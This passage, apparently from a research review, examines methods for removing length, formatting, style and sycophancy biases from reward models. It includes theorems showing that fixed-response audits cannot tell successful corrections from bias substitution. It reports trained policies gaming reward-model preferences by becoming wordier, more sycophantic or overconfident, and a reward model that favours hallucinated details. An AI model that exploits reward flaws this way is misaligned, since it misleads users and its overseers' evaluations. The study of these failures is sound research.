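Removing all of these directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length direction came from mathematics answers, on which the newer models penalise verbosity, so removing it gave longer responses more credit. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores already had a positive pooled correlation with length, and the removal raised the AllenAI model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

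### Why sycophancy and model style resist

Projecting out the agreement direction did not fix sycophancy. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, it cut agreement with wrong suggestions on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%, but on questions the model could not answer alone, its use of correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On the mathematics questions, the AllenAI model accepted more wrong suggestions (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and far fewer helpful ones (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

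Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with an incorrect one, using only the hidden state. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random one of the other) was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The two kinds of agreement have similar representations in the network, so removing one also removes the other, which helps explain the failure.

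They measured model style as how probable a response was under one language model compared with its median probability under nine others. Across 4,800 responses, the average absolute correlation between this measure and the reward was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

Fein and colleagues class style, like sycophancy, as too complex for a linear correction, arguing that it is entangled with content and depends on the prompt. The evidence is weaker for style. After they removed one direction, a style classifier's AUC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, much like the fall for position bias, which they class as simple. The size of the true bias is also uncertain, because the correlations are pooled over prompts and text to which Qwen2.5 assigns high probability may actually be better.

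### Best-of-64 with calibrated scores

A developer can also leave the network alone and correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve $\hat f$ of score against length by locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives nearby responses the most weight. They then subtract it:

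$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat f(\ell(y)),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the number of characters. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor. It raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.11 points on average over 33 reward models, and it improved length-controlled win rates for policies that they trained with DPO on the corrected scores.

The method assumes that answers of any length are equally good on average. The curve also pools data across prompts, so differences between prompts can look like a length bias.

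Lamparth and colleagues retested this calibration with best-of-64. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. The researchers fitted the corrections on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others. Calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation with length, as intended, but slightly increased the average size of the correlation within prompts. The table gives the within-prompt figures for each reward model and the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's picks against the original model's.

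| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
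| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The average increase was small, but most of the correlations changed sign. Four of the five were positive before calibration, and four were negative after it. Calibration significantly improved the win rate for two models, significantly worsened it for two and made no difference to the fifth.

On mathematics problems, all five calibrated models erred in the opposite direction by favouring longer solutions, with correlations of up to 0.146, probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The AllenAI model's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the accuracy of the other four changed by less than a percentage point.

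This retest is not independent, because three of its authors also developed the projection method that it favours. The same figures appear in the paper by Fein and colleagues. The design of the comparison also gives projection an advantage. For AlpacaEval, the researchers computed a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt, so the direction captures the within-prompt differences that the test measures. An obvious way to fix calibration would be to subtract each prompt's average score and length before fitting the curve.

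Projection brought the AllenAI model's correlation between score and length almost to zero, but the answers the model then picked won only 46.2% of comparisons, fewer than with calibration. Removing the correlation evidently removed something useful from that model. On the mathematics problems, projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, and none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points.

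### A second retest of calibration, and CIRM

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared their method, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), against the same calibration. They measured five features of each response: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and word overlap with the prompt. CIRM finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature over 500 examples. Whenever the reward model scores a response, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values, as if all responses had the same amount of the feature. CIRM edited 1.7% of the neurons in the 2-billion-parameter GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger model. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per character.

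| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
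| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy for GRM but reversed it for FsfairX, leaving Hard accuracy 20 points above Easy. Overall accuracy did not change, so the average alone would not have shown the reversal. On RewardBench, calibration raised the accuracy of FsfairX by 3.4 points, in line with Huang and colleagues' original result. The two findings can both be true because the benchmarks contain different mixtures of long and short winning responses.

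Shinoda and colleagues also trained two policies with DPO on labels from each version of the two reward models. Calibration raised the length-controlled win rate in all four runs and lowered the raw win rate in three. With FsfairX and Gemma-2-9B, the length-controlled rate rose from 55.3% to 60.6%, the raw rate fell from 58.6% to 51.3%, and answers became a fifth shorter. It is unclear how much of that drop in the raw rate reflects lost content and how much reflects the judge's preference for long answers.

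They also counted features other than length in Gemma's answers to MT-Bench questions, which few studies of length correction do. With GRM's scores, the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.62 after calibration and to 0.66 with the length penalty. This could be a small case of bias substitution, but the counts are low, and calibration slightly lowered them with FsfairX's scores.

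CIRM avoided these trade-offs partly because it changed so little. In the preference data that FsfairX labelled, the chosen response was longer in 63.2% of the pairs before the edit and 63.4% after it. Policies trained on CIRM's labels still had higher raw and length-controlled win rates in three of the four runs, by one to four points. Less length bias in the labels can't explain the gains for FsfairX, and some of the gains across runs are small enough to be noise.

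### Switching off formatting features

SteerRM, by Sun and colleagues, also edits activity inside the network, but first translates it into features that are easier to interpret. It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Other researchers had already trained such autoencoders on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Sun and colleagues used their 500 matched responses, with and without Markdown, to find features that were consistently more active with Markdown. They set the top ten to zero and converted the list back into a hidden state. Most of the features they found were in the first few layers, where the network represents surface details such as the asterisks that mark bold type.

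SteerRM raised scores on RM-Bench's Hard split by an average of 7.3 points but lowered them by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore shrank from about 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap must come from length bias, which SteerRM does not target.

The features to switch off have to be chosen for each reward model. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in a Skywork model and switched them off in the Tulu 3 reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, so the bias had reversed. Normal accuracy, where format is equal, fell by ten points, so the model had also lost some of its ability to judge content. When they chose features for Tulu itself, Easy accuracy fell only to 86.4% and Normal accuracy stayed the same.

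Their comparison method subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain hidden states at each layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that sparse features are necessary. But this baseline is crude, since it subtracts the same vector from every response, including those with no formatting. Null-space projection removes only as much of a direction as a response contains, and Fein and colleagues used it without a similar drop in accuracy.

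### BiasReducer compared with retraining

Neither SteerRM nor CIRM has a direct comparison with a retrained reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, provide one. (They are a different group from those behind RM-Bench and RRM.) Their method changes only the weights $w$ of the reward head:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w^{\top} C}{C^{\top} C}\, C.$$

Here $C$ is the direction in which hidden states vary with an attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the removal. For a linear reward head, this is the same operation as null-space projection, with $\lambda$ in the role of $\alpha$, because removing a direction from the hidden state has the same effect on the score as removing it from the weights. The methods differ in how they find the direction and how they handle several directions.

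BiasReducer trains a sparse autoencoder with one feature assigned to each attribute, using measured differences between responses and rewrites that change that attribute. The features matched their attributes only moderately (average correlation 0.55), so an edit aimed at length may also remove part of something else. For each new dataset, BiasReducer uses the responses and their scores, without labels for which response is better, to find the attributes that influence the scores most. It then combines the edits for those attributes.

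The researchers compared this with two kinds of further training of the same five reward models. One followed RRM's procedure with borrowed responses, and the other used rewritten pairs that varied one attribute. Arena-StyleConflict is their own set of human votes in which style conflicts with the voter's choice.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM-style training | Training on rewrites | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
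| RM-Bench, Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer had the best average on all three benchmarks, although RRM-style training did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. Part of BiasReducer's advantage comes from adapting to each benchmark's responses, which the retrained models could not do. Without that adaptation, a single edit chosen in advance gained more than RRM-style training on two benchmarks (6.6 points against 4.2, and 10.1 against 4.8) but less on JudgeBiasBench (1.0 against 4.6).

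These benchmarks also reward overcorrection, because the worse response has the more attractive style in most of their pairs. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy split would help rule out overcorrection.

The policy results are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, one using a Mistral-7B reward model with the edits and the other using the same model without them, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the policies' answers.

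| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

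Training on the original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. Training on the edited one reduced sycophancy below its starting level and kept verbosity close to its starting level or lowered it, with equal or better quality. The policies did not shift from exploiting one of these features to exploiting the other. However, the judge did not rate confidence, and the experiment used only one reward model, the one that had gained most from the edits on two of the three benchmarks.

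## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The GRPO test of BiasReducer measured verbosity and sycophancy but not confidence. Lamparth and colleagues measured all three after training a policy with a length penalty. The policy's responses became shorter, as intended, but it also answered fewer trivia questions correctly and expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. They interpret this as bias substitution, in which optimization pressure moves from length to confidence.

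### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. The scores came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues audited. Training used the corrected score

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\ell(y)}{100},$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response. Lamparth and colleagues tried $\lambda = 0$ (no penalty), 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. Every run had 600 steps on general requests from UltraFeedback. At $\lambda = 8$, a 250-token response has to score 8 points higher than a 150-token one to break even.

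They then gave each policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was correct, and an LLM judge compared the answer with the known one. AUROC (also called AUC) is here the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated probability than a random wrong one. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar stated confidence. The sycophancy test measures how often the policy changes a correct answer to a wrong one after the user questions it.

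| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

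GRPO without the penalty barely changed TriviaQA accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the later changes. At $\lambda = 8$, the changes in accuracy, confidence, AUROC and calibration error were all statistically significant. MMLU accuracy held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of knowledge.

The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 at $\lambda = 8$. Of the 19 extra points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

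The harm also varied a lot between runs. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52, whereas sampling 1,000 questions would by itself give a single run an interval of about ±0.03.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, but each figure in the last row has an interval of about ±0.06, so the test could have missed a moderate shift. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest this left little room for an increase.

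### How strong the penalty was

Training without the length penalty added only 12 tokens to the average response, perhaps partly because the setup cut every response off at 256 tokens. A penalty of $\lambda = 4$ brought the average back to about its starting level, and with four seeds its effects on accuracy and confidence were not clearly distinguishable from noise. The clear damage came at $\lambda = 8$, the strongest penalty, which overcorrected length and left responses 22 tokens shorter than before training.

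Lamparth and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model's score depended on length. If the score rose by 1 point per 100 tokens, subtracting 8 points per 100 tokens would leave a penalty of 7. Their definition of a single-axis mitigation (a correction aimed at one feature) requires the score's dependence on that feature to shrink. Without an estimate of the original dependence, we can't tell whether $\lambda = 8$ qualifies.

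For the same reason, the result may not carry over to methods that retrain the reward model. ODIN and FiMi-RM try to make the score independent of length, which removes an incentive to write long responses, whereas a penalty that exceeds the original bias rewards the policy for writing short ones. The experiment also covers only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

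### Why confidence might rise

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds about nine tokens, which lowers the corrected score by 0.72 points at $\lambda = 8$. Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model also gives hedged answers lower scores, so dropping the hedge improves both parts of the corrected score.

Lamparth and colleagues consider this the likely mechanism but did not test it directly. They propose a regression on responses to the same prompt to test whether higher stated confidence raises the reward model's score when length is held constant. If it doesn't, confidence may have risen only because short answers leave no room to express doubt.

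They also measured confidence only on TriviaQA, where they prompted the policy for a probability. They did not test whether the policy's ordinary responses to UltraFeedback prompts became more assertive, or whether those responses got better or worse.

The cause of the fall in accuracy has not been established either. The policy may have refused more questions, but Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They think this explanation is unlikely, partly because the judge compared answers with known ones, but a refusal doesn't match a known answer and would count as an error. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with the same kind of penalty refused too readily. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare refusal rates with and without the penalty.

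The figures for $\lambda = 8$ are slightly inconsistent, which might mean that some replies gave no usable probability. If confidence, accuracy and calibration error all come from the same set of answers, the calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. That gap is at least 0.42 even after allowing for rounding, but the calibration error is 0.41. Certain ways of computing the error would also explain the difference.

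A length penalty could also favour sycophantic responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post.

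Conversely, Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for long responses also became more sycophantic. The GRPO runs do not settle the question, because the test measured whether the model gave in to pushback, not whether it endorsed bad behaviour.

### The outcome classes R0 to R4

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies that start from the same reference policy. One fully optimises the original score and the other the corrected score. $\Delta J$ is the resulting change in average true reward. $\Delta_j$ is the change in the average of spurious feature $j$, for every spurious feature except the one the correction targets.

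| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | R0, successful mitigation | R0-cont, contaminated success |
| Stays the same | R3, silent non-op | R1, neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | R2, overcorrection | R1, harmful bias substitution |

The GRPO result at $\lambda = 8$ is harmful substitution if TriviaQA accuracy is used as the measure of true reward, because accuracy fell and confidence changed. The same runs show neutral substitution if MMLU accuracy is used instead.

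The classes don't depend on how much of the targeted bias remains. A method that removes a tenth of a length bias can be in R0 if true reward rises and nothing else changes. R2 is also narrower than the usual meaning of overcorrection, because it excludes corrections that reverse the length bias without lowering true reward.

A correction can fall in R2 because it is too strong or because it removes real information. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish these causes by applying only a fraction of the correction. For example, if the full correction lowers true reward by 0.2 but half of it raises true reward by 0.1, the full correction was too strong, and scaling it down fixes the problem. If no fraction helps, the targeted feature carried information that the policy needed.

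R4 covers cases in which the class depends on the audit responses the developer used to design the correction. This can happen when the score is a nonlinear function of a feature. In one of the paper's simulations, the score contains $y + y^2$ for the targeted feature $y$. A linear fit gives a coefficient of 1 on audit responses centred at $y = 0$ and −1.40 on responses centred at $y = -1.5$, where the curve slopes downwards. With the same reward model and reference policy, subtracting the first fit lowers true reward by 0.10. Subtracting the second raises true reward by 0.14, because its coefficient is negative and the subtraction therefore adds a bonus for the feature.

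### Four reference policies with identical audits

The paper's main theorem is that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably separate R0, R0-cont, R1 and R2, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. The proof is an example with four reference policies.

Each response in the example consists of three numbers, which the proof leaves abstract. We can think of them as length $y_1$, confidence $y_2$ and quality $y_3$, measured in standard deviations from the average. True reward is quality alone, but the reward model's score is $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$, which also rewards length and confidence. In the audit responses, the three features are independent and normally distributed. In a linear fit on these responses, the score rises by 1 for each unit of length. Subtracting this length term leaves the corrected score $y_2 + y_3$.

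The reference policies also produce normally distributed features with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but length may correlate with the other two. As with any KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. For a single feature with $\beta = 1$ and a score equal to $y$, this turns the bell curve $e^{-y^2/2}$ into

$$e^{-y^2/2}\,e^{y} \propto e^{-(y-1)^2/2},$$

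which is the same curve shifted from 0 to 1. With several features, rewarding one of them also shifts the features that correlate with it. If the score gives feature $i$ the weight $c_i$, the new average of feature $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[y_k] = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i c_i\,\text{Cov}(y_k, y_i).$$

Suppose that in the reference policy's responses, length and quality have a correlation of −0.5, and quality and confidence are uncorrelated. Under the original score, the reward for quality raises average quality by 1, but the reward for length lowers it by 0.5 because longer responses tend to be worse, so average quality is 0.5. The corrected score doesn't reward length, so average quality is 1, and the correction raises true reward by 0.5.

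The table shows all four cases for $\beta = 1$. The arrows run from the policy trained on the original score to the one trained on the corrected score.

| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence | Average quality | Change in true reward | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | +0.5 | R0 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | +0.5 | R0-cont |
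| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | −0.25 | R1, harmful |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | −0.5 | R2 |

(The 0.25 for policy C is a free choice, and any value between 0 and 0.5 would serve. The full proof also limits the features to a large finite range, which keeps the rewards bounded.)

The audit gives the same ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations with length in all four cases, although the correction helps in two and does harm in the other two. The results are identical because the audit uses the original score, the corrected score, the true reward and the features of the audit responses, none of which depends on the reference policy.

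Average confidence and quality are also the same for all four corrected policies. The cases differ in how good the policy would have been without the correction. An evaluator who trained a policy only on the corrected score and measured those two averages could not tell the cases apart.

In policies B and C, the correction lowers confidence from 1.5 to 1, so pressure hasn't moved onto confidence in the ordinary sense, but R1 is defined to include any change, even a decrease. The proof also holds if length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, in which case the correction raises confidence from 0.5 to 1. That version resembles the GRPO runs, in which shorter responses went with greater confidence.

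### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that a correction can pass every audit and still fail in training. It does not estimate how often this happens, because Lamparth and colleagues were free to choose the correlations.

The proof also holds only if the audit responses come from a source other than the reference policy. If developers sample the audit responses from the reference policy and know $\beta$, they can estimate the outcome without training. They weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, once with the original score and once with the corrected score, and compare the weighted averages of quality and other features.

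This works only for mild optimization. At $\beta = 0.02$, the value in the GRPO runs, scoring one point higher multiplies a response's weight by $e^{50}$, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

Tests on fixed responses predict policy results to some extent. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimized policies against each. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But these reward models differed in overall quality. A correction for one bias often changes accuracy by only a point or two, so accuracy is probably a weaker guide to the correction's effects.

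The paper also shows that tests using only the ranking of responses can't detect a change in the scale of the scores, although scale affects the trained policy. In the example above, removing length reduces the variance of the scores from 3 to 2 and their standard deviation by 18%. Training on the corrected scores is therefore like multiplying them by 1.22 to restore the original spread and then using a $\beta$ that is 22% higher. Some of a correction's apparent benefit or harm could come from this weaker optimization. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction, which takes almost no effort.

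### What evidence is enough

A companion theorem states what an evaluator would need to separate the classes: responses from both optimized policies, the true reward of those responses, and a list of the spurious features. Averaging over the responses gives $\Delta J$ and each $\Delta_j$, which determine the class by definition, so the proof takes only a few lines.

True reward is hard to measure on open-ended prompts. Evaluators often use an LLM judge instead, but a judge that shares the reward model's preferences may score the substitution of one spurious feature for another as an improvement. Evaluators can also miss a substitution if their list of spurious features is incomplete. For example, if they track only length, confidence and sycophancy, they may not notice that the policy has started to invent supporting details.

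That possibility is realistic for the reward model in the GRPO runs. According to Lamparth and colleagues, another group tested it for 17 suspected biases in 2026 and found ten features that it rewards but a strong LLM judge penalizes. These features include triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official, and hallucinated details.

Because measurements are noisy, Lamparth and colleagues normally treat a change as zero if it lies within sampling error. The less data an evaluator has, the more likely this rule is to find no substitution. An evaluator with 50 responses per policy could miss a rise in confidence that 5,000 responses would reveal, and might then place the correction in R0. Lamparth and colleagues also allow a tolerance set as a fraction of the feature's original average. This would be a better standard if evaluators fixed the tolerance in advance and required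 the whole confidence interval to fall within it.

### The length dependence left in R-DPO

A gap between fixed responses and a policy's own responses also appears in DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained policies on human comparisons of dialogues and of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen dialogue responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet the DPO policies wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data.

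Their method, R-DPO, starts from the reinforcement learning objective with a penalty of $\alpha$ per token:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The optimal policy for this objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. DPO's implicit reward $\hat r$ therefore equals $r - \alpha|y|$, and the Bradley-Terry loss has to compare $\hat r + \alpha|y|$ for the two responses:

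$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r) + \alpha|y_c| - \alpha|y_r|\big).$$

The length terms account for part of the annotators' preference for long responses, much as ODIN's length head does, so there is less pressure on the policy to learn that preference. At the start of training, $\hat r$ is the same for both responses in a pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer has a gradient proportional to 0.27, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the gradient is proportional to 0.73.

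R-DPO brought response lengths close to those of the model before preference training. GPT-4 compared these responses with the chosen responses in the data. At $\beta = 0.05$, the win rate for summaries fell from about 56% to 45% and 44% at the two penalty strengths. Park and colleagues call the decrease insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. With 256 samples per policy, the drops are about 2.5 and 2.7 standard errors. They are moderate evidence of harm because they are the largest among twelve penalised settings, though they would be convincing for a single planned comparison. GPT-4's preference for longer text could also have contributed to the drops.

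The penalty did not remove length from the implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues report that in 11 of the 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward among the policy's own responses. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.44 to 0.61 in magnitude. For ordinary DPO, they describe the relation as weak on the preference data and much stronger on the policy's responses. A check on the preference data alone would therefore have missed most of the relation.

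This is evidence of residual bias, not of substitution, because Park and colleagues did not track other features such as confidence. A share of variance also has no sign, so these figures alone can't show whether the model still prefers long responses or the penalty overcorrected. Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, some of its relation with length may come from the summation itself.

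### Similar shifts in image classifiers and other systems

Researchers saw substitution in image classifiers before anyone described it in reward models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Zhiheng Li and colleagues found in 2023 that training a classifier to ignore one shortcut could make it rely more on another. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not in later use.

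Suppose most photos of cows in a training set show both grass and a fence. Developers edit the backgrounds so that grass no longer predicts the label. The fence still does, so the classifier can reduce its loss by relying more on the fence. It may then do worse on cows without a fence than it did before the correction.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect and adds that real data contain several shortcuts, while any collection of edited images covers only some of them. It also notes that there is no theory of when the effect happens. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, criticises the usual tests because they mainly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts. An audit of a reward model's length correlation has the same limitation.

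The comparison has limits. Developers can search a classifier's fixed set of training images for a second shortcut, but a policy writes new responses during training and may find a feature that hardly occurs in the preference data.

Similar trade-offs may occur in language models, but the evidence is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a policy with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Giving relevance more weight made the responses shorter and lowered the other two rewards. Wu and colleagues interpreted this as competition between the objectives. The reward scores come from the reward models used in training, so they aren't independent evidence that the responses became less accurate.

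### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and asked which outcome class the evidence supports.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the evidence can't certify success | 12 |
| Undetermined | 13 |

The twelve works in the middle group report better policies, usually according to a judge or a benchmark. Those results are consistent with success, contaminated success, or even harmful substitution if the measure did not detect the damage, as MMLU accuracy would not have in the GRPO runs. Few of these works tracked any other behaviour in the trained policy. RRM reported length. Crome reported length and refusals, and refusals of harmless prompts were 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with the uncorrected reward model.

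Most of the thirteen undetermined works either trained no policy or did not isolate the correction's effect on true reward. An undetermined result does not mean that the method fails. Most of these works appeared before anyone had formulated the demanding standard of evidence that Lamparth and colleagues set.

The five failures also differ from one another. They are length balancing by Singhal and colleagues, the retest of length balancing by Bu and colleagues, R-DPO, post-hoc calibration and null-space projection. The evidence on calibration and projection comes from a best-of-64 retest by Lamparth and colleagues, in which both methods improved results for some reward models and worsened them for others. Bu and colleagues' own method, ALBM, improved the policy.

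None of the five failures comes with the measurements needed to tell harmful substitution from overcorrection, so the survey contains no confirmed case of bias substitution in a published method. The GRPO runs are the only experiment in the paper that measured both a drop in accuracy and a shift in an untargeted feature in a trained language model.
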